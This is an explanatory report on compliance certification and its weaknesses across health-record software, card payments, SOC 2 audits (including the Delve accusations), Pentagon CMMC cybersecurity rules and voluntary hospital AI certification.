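Vendors need to know what to build, and certifiers need a shared procedure to apply the same requirement consistently, so there are good reasons to publish the test procedure. But the test data can stay secret until the day of the test. If the data is published too, vendors in a hurry will build to pass the examples rather than to meet the requirement.

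The accreditation body would not have helped much either, because a competent certifier following the procedure correctly would still have passed the software.

The government had originally relied on certification, which tested what eClinicalWorks's product could do on one occasion. The settlement required much closer scrutiny of the company itself. For five years an outside organisation would assess its systems for controlling software quality and report twice a year to the company and the HHS inspector general. The company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated versions free and let them move their data to a competitor without charge.

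### Later cases against vendors

The government brought further cases against health-record vendors under the same Act. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against NextGen Healthcare, filed in order to settle, accuses the company of making false statements and causing providers to submit false claims for incentive payments. The athenahealth case was about sales methods rather than testing. The department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against athenahealth alleges that the company paid kickbacks from 2014 to 2020 to get health-care providers and other vendors to buy and recommend its records product, and treated potential clients to all-expenses-paid trips to sporting events. The department also brought a third *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2022) against Modernizing Medicine.

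In each case the government joined a lawsuit that private plaintiffs had already started. The certifiers and the federal office overseeing them dealt with the products far more regularly than the courts did, but the largest penalties followed from information that individuals brought forward.

### Testing in real use

Congress responded to the limits of one-off testing in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Its implementing rules require vendors to test how their certified products exchange data once customers are using them. ONC can also review certified products directly instead of leaving this to the certifiers, as Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes.

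eClinicalWorks was one of the companies that had to carry out these tests. Its report for 2022, *Real World Testing* (2023), covered electronic prescribing among other functions. Typing in a few codes does little to help a vendor pass this kind of test, because real doctors prescribe whatever their patients need. But the vendor planned the testing and reported the results itself. Real-world testing was therefore more realistic but less independent than the test it replaced, in which an outsider checked the software under artificial conditions.

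ONC (2024) tightened the system with a rule known as HTI-1. Vendors had to include updated versions of already certified products in their real-world tests and begin reporting statistics on how customers used their software. HTI-1 also extended certification to AI. Software that offered doctors predictions, such as a patient's risk of an illness, had to display "source attributes", which described the data used to train the model and how the developer had checked it on different groups of patients. Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools.

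ONC soon began to reverse course. In April 2025 it announced that it would not fully enforce some of its requirements, and in December it proposed, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to reduce the duties on real-world testing and reporting. Before the rule was final, Drummond Group, which is itself in the certification business, was already telling vendors in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* (2026) that ONC no longer expected them to submit real-world test plans.

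### Fewer criteria from December 2026

The December 2025 proposal, called HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more. The final version, released in October 2026, removes only 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, including those on privacy and security (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC also put off a decision on its proposals about information blocking, the practice of obstructing the exchange of patients' records (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

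Vendors of certified health-record software no longer have to provide AI labels that show doctors what data a predictive tool learned from, or meet the federal requirements for managing the tool's risks. They may still do both, so this part of the standard has become voluntary again less than three years after ONC made it a condition of certification.

ONC expects the changes to save vendors $1.55 billion, the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever. Some of those savings would disappear if a later administration restored the requirements. The estimate also covers only compliance costs. It leaves out what doctors lose if they no longer know how a prediction was made, and what a practice loses if its software has a fault that nobody tested for.

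The main trade group for these vendors, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the rule and was pleased that ONC had dropped or postponed some proposals it had opposed. ONC describes the cuts as making room for new requirements. It wants future criteria to focus on interfaces that let one program request data from another in a common format called FHIR. Michael Lipinski, the ONC official named as the rule's contact, told Federal News Network's *Agencies continue making decisions that will shape how federal programs operate* (2026) that the aim was to coordinate care and put patients in control of their data.

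Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

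## Payment and cloud software: security standards enforced by contract

Makers of health-record software needed a certificate because their customers' federal money depended on it. Shops face similar demands from the banks that handle their card payments, and companies that sell cloud software face them from their customers' purchasing departments. Three US states wrote parts of the card standard into law, but in both industries the standards became binding mainly through private contracts.

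### How card networks bind shops they have no contract with

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Visa, Mastercard and other large card networks agreed on it in the mid-2000s, after running separate security programmes. Among other things, organisations must encrypt card numbers they send over public networks and must not keep the short security code printed on a card once the bank has approved the payment.

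A shop usually has no contract with Visa or Mastercard, so the networks enforce the standard through banks.

1. The network's rules oblige the bank that processes a merchant's card payments to make sure the merchant follows the standard.
2. The bank writes the standard into its agreement with the merchant, along with a clause that makes the merchant responsible for any penalties.
3. If the merchant breaks the standard, or thieves steal card data from it, the network charges the bank.
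4. The bank recovers the money from the merchant, sometimes by deducting it from the merchant's card takings.

A merchant that objects to the rules can stop taking cards, but few shops could survive that. It also has trouble contesting a penalty, because the network penalises the merchant's bank, which has little reason to fight a charge it can pass on to the merchant. After a breach at the shoe retailer Genesco, its banks passed on millions of dollars in Visa penalties, and Genesco sued Visa directly.

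The card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard and qualifies private firms as assessors. The Council can disqualify an assessor but leaves fining merchants to the networks. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. Merchants choose and pay their assessors, just as hospitals choose and pay their accreditors.

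Minnesota's legislators wrote one rule from the standard into law, banning businesses from keeping security codes, PIN data or the full contents of the magnetic stripe after a payment. Businesses that break the ban must reimburse banks for the costs of a breach. Nevada required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of the whole standard. In return, a business that complies is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. Unlike OSHA, which adopted fixed editions of standards, Nevada binds businesses to each new version the Council publishes.

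Under Washington's law, large businesses that handle card data carelessly must reimburse banks for replacing customers' cards after a breach, unless the data was encrypted or the business had passed an assessment within the previous year. The law makes the assessment irrevocable for this purpose, so a bank cannot defeat the safe harbour by showing that the business had since stopped complying. The card networks do reopen the question of compliance, as they did with Heartland Payment Systems.

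### Heartland and the meaning of "compliant"

Heartland processed card payments for American merchants. In the late 2000s, intruders got into its network through a weakness in a web application and installed software that captured card data in transit. They took the details of more than 100 million cards. An assessor had found Heartland compliant with PCI DSS less than a year before the company disclosed the breach.

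Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, and a Visa executive said that no breached organisation had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, blamed the assessors for telling the company it was secure. Heartland paid tens of millions of dollars to settle with the card networks and card-issuing banks.

Visa's claim is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any company that has suffered a breach will turn out to have broken some rule. PCI DSS contains hundreds of detailed requirements, investigators already know that something has failed, and their findings affect who pays. Carr's complaint was also weak in one respect, since an assessor checks a sample of systems over a short period and cannot vouch for compliance in the months that follow. But a company that has paid for an assessment and passed it can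 reasonably expect some credit for it, and Washington's legislators agreed.

None of this shows whether the standard prevents thefts. To find out, researchers would need to compare merchants that must follow it with similar merchants that don't have to, and the networks' contracts leave very few merchants exempt.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A business that keeps its customer records on another company's cloud software cannot easily check how that company protects them, so it usually asks for a System and Organization Controls 2 (SOC 2) report. For this report, an independent accountant tests the software company's safeguards, called controls, against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC reports date from 2011, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

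The software company describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant must design and carry out the tests and give an opinion. There are two types of report.

- Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date. If the company says it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day, the accountant checks that it has a procedure capable of doing so.
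- Type 2 also covers how the controls operated over a period of months. The accountant takes a sample of employees who left during that time and checks when the company closed their accounts.

A company that has just written its procedures can get a Type 1 report even if nobody has ever followed them. A Type 2 report is much better evidence, though it covers only a past period and the items the accountant sampled.

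The company also chooses how much the accountant examines. The AICPA's criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. A report can cover one or more of these, as AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. She says SOC 2 is "not a certification", because two companies with reports may have undergone quite different examinations. Many companies still advertise it as if it were one. The reports go only to a restricted group of readers, so the public cannot see what the accountant checked.

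### How purchasing departments made it compulsory

No general law requires software companies to have a SOC 2 report. Pawlicki calls it "a market imperative", and many companies seek one because a contract with a business partner requires it. A purchasing department approving dozens of suppliers asks each one for the report and can delay the sale until it arrives. A supplier without a report may lose the sale to a competitor with one. Once enough large buyers ask for the report, even a small start-up has to pay for an examination before it can sell to them.

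The pressure on software companies is weaker than the pressure on merchants, because a software company can still sell to customers who do not ask for a security report. It is also less consistent, because each purchasing department decides for itself whether to read the report, while Visa's rules apply to every bank in its network.

The seller pays for the report that the buyer relies on, so sellers have a reason to look for an examination that is cheap, quick and unlikely to find problems. Buyers can correct this only by rejecting bad reports. Jeff Cook, a principal at an audit firm, told the Journal of Accountancy that a rejected report is "not worth the paper it's on".

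### Automated compliance and cheap audits

Dozens of companies now sell software that collects the evidence for a SOC 2 examination. The software connects directly to a client's systems, which even accountants who complain about these vendors accept is more efficient than having staff submit screenshots and spreadsheets. Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the reports, so some refer clients to a network of accounting firms, often small ones. Some vendors promise results within weeks, or even hours.

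Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said that mid-sized audit firms face "intense fee pressures". Terry O'Brien, another member of the group, described reports for different clients that were identical except for the logo. Both work for firms that sell more expensive examinations, so they have a financial interest in this criticism. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

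In April 2026, the AICPA published guidance on how these arrangements can compromise an accountant (*SOC engagements*, Journal of Accountancy). An accountant who gets most of their clients from one vendor may be reluctant to fail any of those clients. Vendors may set deadlines regardless of how much work an examination needs, or sell a package that includes the examination and fix its price. The AICPA warned that a vendor that controls the audit fee may impair the accountant's independence, and that promises of a "100% pass rate" may break its advertising rules.

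### The accusations against Delve

In December 2025, several hundred clients of Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, received an anonymous email claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those clients published an analysis of the leaked files. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and having accountants rubber-stamp them.

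The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them shared the same sentence about security software on staff devices. All 259 of the Type 2 reports had identical test procedures and conclusions. Each listed four controls as untestable, supposedly because the relevant event had not happened. According to the reports, no client had reported a security incident, lost a customer or significantly changed anyone's responsibilities. The fourth control concerned cyber insurance, and the reason given was that no cyber incident had occurred, which has no bearing on whether the company was insured.

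The claim about responsibilities is the hardest to believe. If each client independently had a 95 percent chance of getting through the period without a change in responsibilities, the chance that all 259 would do so is about one in 600,000 (0.95^259). Even at 99 percent per client, it is only about 7 percent, and start-ups reorganise more often than the 99 percent figure implies.

Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It said it uses templates that auditors provide, and that overlap is natural because clients adopt a standard set of controls. It also described its pre-filled board minutes as starting points that customers were responsible for correcting.

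Standard controls would explain why the descriptions match, but not why accountants who had examined 259 companies separately would report the same results in the same words, with the same missing verb. Delve's better defence is that the leaked files were drafts, as its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients. Auditors could have replaced the stock findings before signing. DeepDelver insists that they did not, and comparing the drafts with the signed reports would settle the matter.

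Delve later softened its position. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised and admitted that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal data for a smear campaign. If true, that is a good reason to distrust the writer's motives, but it does not explain the wording of the files. Several well-known clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

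DeepDelver's account of being a client is also useful, partly because it is unflattering to the writer. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once DeepDelver's company mentioned a competitor. The company's staff accepted minutes of board meetings that had never happened and security policies they knew were inaccurate. Delve's software used those policies to answer security questionnaires from the company's customers, and the company kept quiet because it wanted the sales.

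Quite a few large customers never looked at the report. Others asked for evidence, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company had never commissioned one, and it lost several deals. Nobody can check this anonymous story, but it is a plausible description of how a weak audit survives. The company that paid for the audit had no reason to complain until a customer asked questions.

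### Who checks the accountants

Accounting firms that perform SOC 2 examinations undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work. According to the AICPA, reviewers must include SOC 2 work in their sample, and they read working papers and interview staff. Unlike the state inspectors who conducted validation surveys of hospitals and laboratories, they do not normally retest the software company's security, so they may not notice false evidence if the paperwork is in order.

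A new firm can also operate without a peer review for some time, since its first is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. Until then, customers may mistake enrolment for proof of quality. Rubbinaccio's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026) identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 examinations among 24,041 peer review records. Rubbinaccio works for a compliance vendor, as do several others who have written about the problem.

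Probo, another vendor, was among the angriest. The company published *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) the day after DeepDelver's accusations began circulating, complaining that people had repeatedly reported audit firms for worthless reports and that no firm had faced meaningful discipline. Pawlicki stressed that most reports are sound, but said that firms enrolled in peer review should expect reviewers to find deficiencies if they sign boilerplate reports without doing the work. She added that accountants outside the programme who sign fraudulent reports are breaking state law.

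In May 2026, the AICPA changed its instructions to peer reviewers, telling them that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic, the reviewer may now pick several examinations, often about five, by different partners, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the people leading reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients. A firm that fails its review may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its completed work.

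Comparing files is a sensible test for the kind of copying alleged at Delve, and a reviewer with a single file could not do it. It would be less effective against a firm that varied its wording, which software can now do very easily. The institute was also considering a SOC Quality Center, which would give participating firms a quality badge.

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria that would remove overlapping requirements and add points for auditors to consider about AI, such as training data and attempts to manipulate a model through its prompts (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). By then the institute had also begun offering a separate certification for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Comments on the proposed criteria are due by January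 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027.

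## Defence contractors: from self-declared to inspected cybersecurity

A cloud software company can look for customers who do not ask for a security report, but a defence contractor has less choice because the US Department of Defense can put the same demand into all of its contracts. The Department, also known as the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three quarters of them small businesses. Many of these companies store sensitive government information on their own computers, and foreign states try to steal it.

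### From guidance to a contract clause

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards but does not regulate defence contractors, published Special Publication 800-171 in the mid-2010s. It now sets 110 security requirements for organisations outside the government that hold controlled unclassified information (unclassified government information that still needs protection). The requirements include staff training, two-factor login and monitoring for risks.

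The Pentagon made this guidance binding through a clause in its contracts. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a version of the clause from October 2016. Contractors have had to follow the standard since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS. Any company that signed such a contract promised to meet the requirements, and for eight years the government largely took its word for it.

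The Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all of them in violation. This result shows that a signature on a contract was poor evidence of compliance. It does not show how easily a spy could have got in, because the sample was small and a company can violate the standard by missing one of its 110 requirements.

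*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026, while many contractors doubted that the scores were accurate. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys published that week, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which found a similar gap between contractors' confidence in their compliance and their ability to prove it. Both firms sell to contractors worried about compliance, so they benefit from such findings.

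### Three levels of inspection

In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework for its contractors' cybersecurity. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors meet the existing requirements and adds a few more for the most sensitive work. Small firms complained that the first version was complicated and expensive. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version, with fewer levels and more self-assessment, and then spent almost four years finishing the rules.

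| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information provided or produced under a contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

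At Level 2, contractors can assess themselves unless they handle information in one of the defence categories, such as technical data on military equipment or naval nuclear propulsion. Contractors that handle such information need an outside assessor, who reads their policies and technical records, interviews staff and tests some of the security measures. Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

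The officials running a purchase choose the required CMMC level, and a bidder must have reached it by the time the Department awards the contract. Under the older rules, a contractor could cover many gaps with a written plan to fix them later. CMMC is stricter. According to government-contracts lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, only a narrow group of requirements can wait at Level 2, and the contractor must meet them within 180 days.

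NIST issued a third revision of the standard in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the second, from 2020. Officials at the programme's accreditation body and its training arm told GAO that they could need up to a year to update courses and exams once the Department changes its rules. OSHA had the same problem with fixed editions, but its delays lasted several decades, compared with about two years here.

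### Who approves the assessors

The Department contracted a private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, to approve assessors at no cost to the government. The Cyber AB authorises the firms that inspect contractors, publishes the procedure they follow and decides appeals when contractors dispute results. Individual assessors need a certificate from a separate training organisation. That organisation was a subsidiary of the Cyber AB until the end of 2025, when the Cyber AB announced that ISACA, a professional association, would take over the subsidiary's role.

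Before the Cyber AB can authorise an assessment firm, the Pentagon's own assessors must examine the firm's computer systems against the same 110 requirements. This is sensible because an assessor learns where its clients' defences are weak, which would make it an attractive target. But the examination shows only that the firm can protect its own data, not how well it judges other companies' defences. The Medicare agency learned how well private inspectors judged hospitals by sending someone to reinspect those they had passed.

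Contractors pay their assessors, as hospitals do, so a strict firm again risks losing business to a lenient one.

### Ninety-two firms

The Department planned to introduce the programme in four phases.

1. From November 10, 2025, new contracts could require self-assessment.
2. From November 10, 2026, they could require outside assessment at Level 2.
3. From November 2027, they could require government assessment at Level 3.
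4. From November 2028, the requirements would apply to all the contracts the programme covers.

Phase 2 never started, because the Department suspended it in July 2026. Officials gave the shortage of assessors as one reason.

By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessor firms, and 633 people held an assessor's certificate. The Department expected about 80,000 companies to need an outside assessment (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors to cut waiting times and fees.

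GAO had asked the Department what it would do if the private sector could not supply enough assessors. Officials replied that they had not assessed such risks because these were outside the Department's control, and that they could always waive the requirement. GAO pointed out that programmes should plan for external risks under the Department's own risk management guide. Frequent waivers would also defeat the purpose of the inspections.

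In *Rulemaking by Memo*, a critique of the suspension, McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) deny that there was a shortage. Using the Cyber AB's monthly figures, they count 1,666 outside certifications between November 2025 and June 2026, with the monthly number rising from 123 to 279. They calculate that assessors working at half capacity could have issued about 2,939. The Department had expected about 500 companies to get certified in the first year.

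These figures show that assessors had time to spare in the first half of 2026, before most contractors needed them, but not that there would have been enough assessors later. To certify 80,000 companies every three years, assessors would have to complete about 2,200 assessments a month. McLaughlin and Rishikof put output at just over 400 a month with assessors at half capacity, which implies roughly 800 at full capacity, little more than a third of what the programme would eventually need. New assessment firms could have closed some of the gap by 2028, particularly if contractors had kept moving onto shared systems run by service providers that already held a certificate. But firms will not hire assessors for work that may never come, so the Department's hesitation probably made the shortage worse.

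The official comparison, by contrast, overstates the shortage of assessors. SBA (2026), a press release from the Small Business Administration, compared more than 120,000 small businesses with "about 100 approved assessors". The 100 are firms, not individual assessors, and the 120,000 include businesses that could have assessed themselves.

### What it costs and who pays

Cost estimates differ mainly in what they include. The Pentagon estimated that an initial outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. Only about $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and the rest covers the company's preparation, paperwork and staff time. The Small Business Administration estimated costs of up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

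The Pentagon did not count the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors had been obliged to meet them since 2017, while the Small Business Administration counted total compliance costs. A firm that has never done the work may need new equipment, encryption, cloud hosting and security staff, which CSIS notes can cost more than the assessment. By the government's figures, about two thirds of the burden therefore remains when a firm no longer needs an outside assessor.

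Small firms have two stronger complaints. Large contractors often demand Level 2 from suppliers whose work does not currently involve controlled information, in case it does later. A newcomer must also pay for its security before it has won any defence work, while established rivals can spread the cost over existing contracts.

The Department's early answer was that contractors could recover the money. In March 2025 an official expected them to "pass it on to the government" through their rates, according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). That helps a company whose contract reimburses its costs, but a company with a fixed-price contract has to guess the cost in its next bid and recovers nothing if it loses. The Department declined industry's request to state in the rules that reassessment costs would be reimbursable. CSIS suggests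 government loans, which would deal with the newcomer's problem without weakening the inspection.

### The suspension

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War changed its position and largely agreed with the small firms. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) said the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, opened a 60-day review. The standard, the contract clause and the self-assessments stayed in force, and the Department said it would carry out some inspections itself.

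Some purchasing offices had already begun requiring outside assessments. Besides postponing the deadline, the Department told them to remove that requirement from open solicitations and, at the next opportunity, from signed contracts. New contracts could require no more than self-assessment.

McLaughlin and Rishikof doubt that this was lawful. The programme rests on two regulations that went through public comment, and neither has been repealed. They concede that the Department could slow the phase-in schedule set by its own rules. But they argue that removing requirements from existing contracts changes what the rules demand, which an agency can do only through the same public procedure. The Secretary of Labor made the opposite mistake in 1971, when he made advice mandatory without the full procedure. McLaughlin and Rishikof also complain that officials did not consider the money that assessor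 firms and contractors had spent in reliance on the published date.

Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which has an interest in the programme's survival, told the Department that its private, market-based model was "the converse of bureaucracy", but accepted that the programme could cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

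In September, Davies said that more than half of the over 1,100 responses the Department received favoured a pause and some reform, according to MeriTalk. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses, which Federal News Network obtained. In these summaries, respondents frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and not knowing which information they had to protect, and some objected to the price of outside assessments. Most of these complaints concern the standard that the Department left in force, rather than the inspection it suspended.

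Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps in October. The options included clearer labelling of controlled information, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. By the end of October the Department had approved none of them.

Despite the Phase 2 pause, most respondents to an October survey by Redspin were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells certification services, so its respondents were probably more interested in certification than most contractors. Still, a large contractor can ask its suppliers for a certificate whether or not the Pentagon does.

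### The price of a false statement

While outside assessment is on hold, the government depends heavily on punishing contractors who misstate their security under the False Claims Act, the law behind the eClinicalWorks settlement. That case was harder to make because the government had to connect the vendor's misstatements to payments claimed by its customers. A case against a defence contractor is simpler because the company that overstates its security also bills the government.

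A false certification is enough to make a contractor liable, even if nothing was stolen. In recent settlements, the defence contractor MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. Ramish and Prince warn that the suspension may increase contractors' legal risk, since those handling controlled information must now vouch for their own compliance to stay eligible for contracts.

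Whether this deters a dishonest firm depends on the chance that the government finds out. Suppose a firm could save the $388,600 that the Small Business Administration estimates for self-assessed compliance, and that its only penalty would be a settlement. If the settlement were the size of Georgia Tech's, the firm would gain on average by cheating unless the chance of discovery was above about 44 percent. If it were the size of MORSE's, the threshold would be about 8 percent. Cheating is less attractive in practice, because a contractor can also lose its contracts and most firms would save less than the full amount. But an outside assessment every three years would have made discovery much more likely, and the Department has stopped requiring one.

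## Hospital AI: the accreditors' first voluntary guidance

Hospital accreditation began as a voluntary programme, and nearly fifty years later it became a way for hospitals to qualify for Medicare. American accreditors are now writing standards for how hospitals use AI, and these are also voluntary so far. More than 80 percent of American physicians already use AI professionally, over twice the share in 2023, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (2026). Only 27 percent of clinicians in a Wolters Kluwer report said they knew how their organisations were handling AI governance.

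In June 2025 the Joint Commission partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. CHAI's backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. The Joint Commission (2025) announced that the partners aimed to spread AI guidance to over 80 percent of the country's healthcare organisations. CHAI had earlier promoted a national network of laboratories to vet AI products, but Fierce Healthcare reported that this plan was dead by the end of 2025. The project with the Joint Commission instead dealt with the hospitals that use AI products.

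### What the guidance asks a hospital to do

The Joint Commission and CHAI published the first document from their partnership, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, on September 17, 2025. It has seven elements and covers tools for diagnosis and treatment as well as scheduling, note-taking and billing.

1. Policies and governance. Someone with technical expertise leads the hospital's use of AI, and the governing board gets regular updates.
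2. Patient privacy and transparency. The hospital protects patients' data and, when appropriate, tells them that AI directly affects their care.
3. Data security. The hospital encrypts data, restricts access and limits by contract what vendors can do with it.
4. Ongoing quality monitoring.
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events involving AI.
6. Assessment of risk and bias.
7. Education and training for the staff who use the tools.

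Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it would tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. The guidance gives the example of a tool developed mostly on young, healthy people, which may work less well for older people. But a vendor can decline to answer, and now that ONC is dropping its AI labels for health-record software, hospitals will depend more on what they can negotiate with vendors.

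Once a tool is in use, the hospital should decide who is responsible for monitoring it, test its performance regularly and set up a dashboard. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork, and a vendor's update may call for an extra check. Hospitals can also have the vendor monitor the tool, which saves effort but means the vendor is assessing its own product.

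Small hospitals also see too few patients to notice when a tool gets worse. Suppose a tool detects 90 percent of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an update reduces that to 80 percent. In a hospital with 20 cases a quarter, the tool still has about a 21 percent chance of catching at least 18 of them and seeming to work normally. An unchanged tool would miss four or more cases in about 13 percent of quarters, and the hospital may raise a false alarm. With 200 cases, either mistake would be very rare. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to get useful answers, but the guidance treats monitoring mainly as a local job.

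The guidance encourages hospitals to share information about accidents. If an AI tool harms a patient or nearly does, the hospital should record the event in its usual incident system. Where appropriate, it should also send the details, without identifying the patient or itself, to an outside body such as the Joint Commission or a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that takes confidential reports. If the tool is a regulated medical device, the hospital should report through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) channels. CHAI was also planning a registry. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its own reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026).

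The partners preferred voluntary reporting because they thought a regulatory burden could stifle innovation. Voluntary reports let hospitals learn from each other's accidents, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many events went unreported. The guidance also leaves reporting to the hospital, and has no equivalent of the notices that tell laboratory staff how to complain directly to the College of American Pathologists.

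Almost every provision uses "should", often softened by "when possible" or "as appropriate". OSHA's experience in the 1970s suggests that regulators could not simply replace "should" with "shall". The change would achieve little anyway, because the guidance sets no minimum accuracy or testing interval, so an inspector would have trouble proving that a hospital had violated it.

### Playbooks and a certificate

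The guidance was meant to lead to more detailed playbooks and then to a voluntary certification programme based on them. According to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, a playbook was due by the end of 2025. CHAI released several in May 2026, after workshops and consultation with more than 100 healthcare organisations. They set out baseline controls under eight headings, including risk assessment and managing outside suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

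The Joint Commission launched the certification in early June. Its standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Incident reporting no longer has its own heading, although it may come under monitoring. The certificate applies to an organisation, not to any AI product. Applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

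Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, announced on July 29 that it was the first to earn the certificate. It appears to be the only holder so far. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said many of the coalition's health systems were preparing to apply.

The review took three weeks and worked much like a hospital inspection. Joel Klein, the system's chief digital officer, described it in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asked for everything related to it, including the vendor's contract, the data used to evaluate the tool and the risk assessment. The assessor then asked staff whether they used the tool, ignored it or followed it without question. An emergency nurse said the team treated its output as one more piece of data,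 like a blood count.

This is a much better test than reading policies, because it can expose a procedure that the hospital has written down but does not follow. But an assessor who works from the hospital's inventory cannot pick a tool that the hospital forgot to list. CMS sent state inspectors to check accreditors' work in hospital accreditation, but it has no reason to do the same here because Medicare does not rely on the certificate.

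### The rival programmes

URAC, a nonprofit that has accredited pharmacies, health plans and other healthcare businesses for decades, launched its own AI accreditation programme in September 2025. Its chief executive, Shawn Griffin, said URAC had seen no need for one while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force. After President Trump rescinded it, URAC wondered "who is looking out for the patients here?", according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*.

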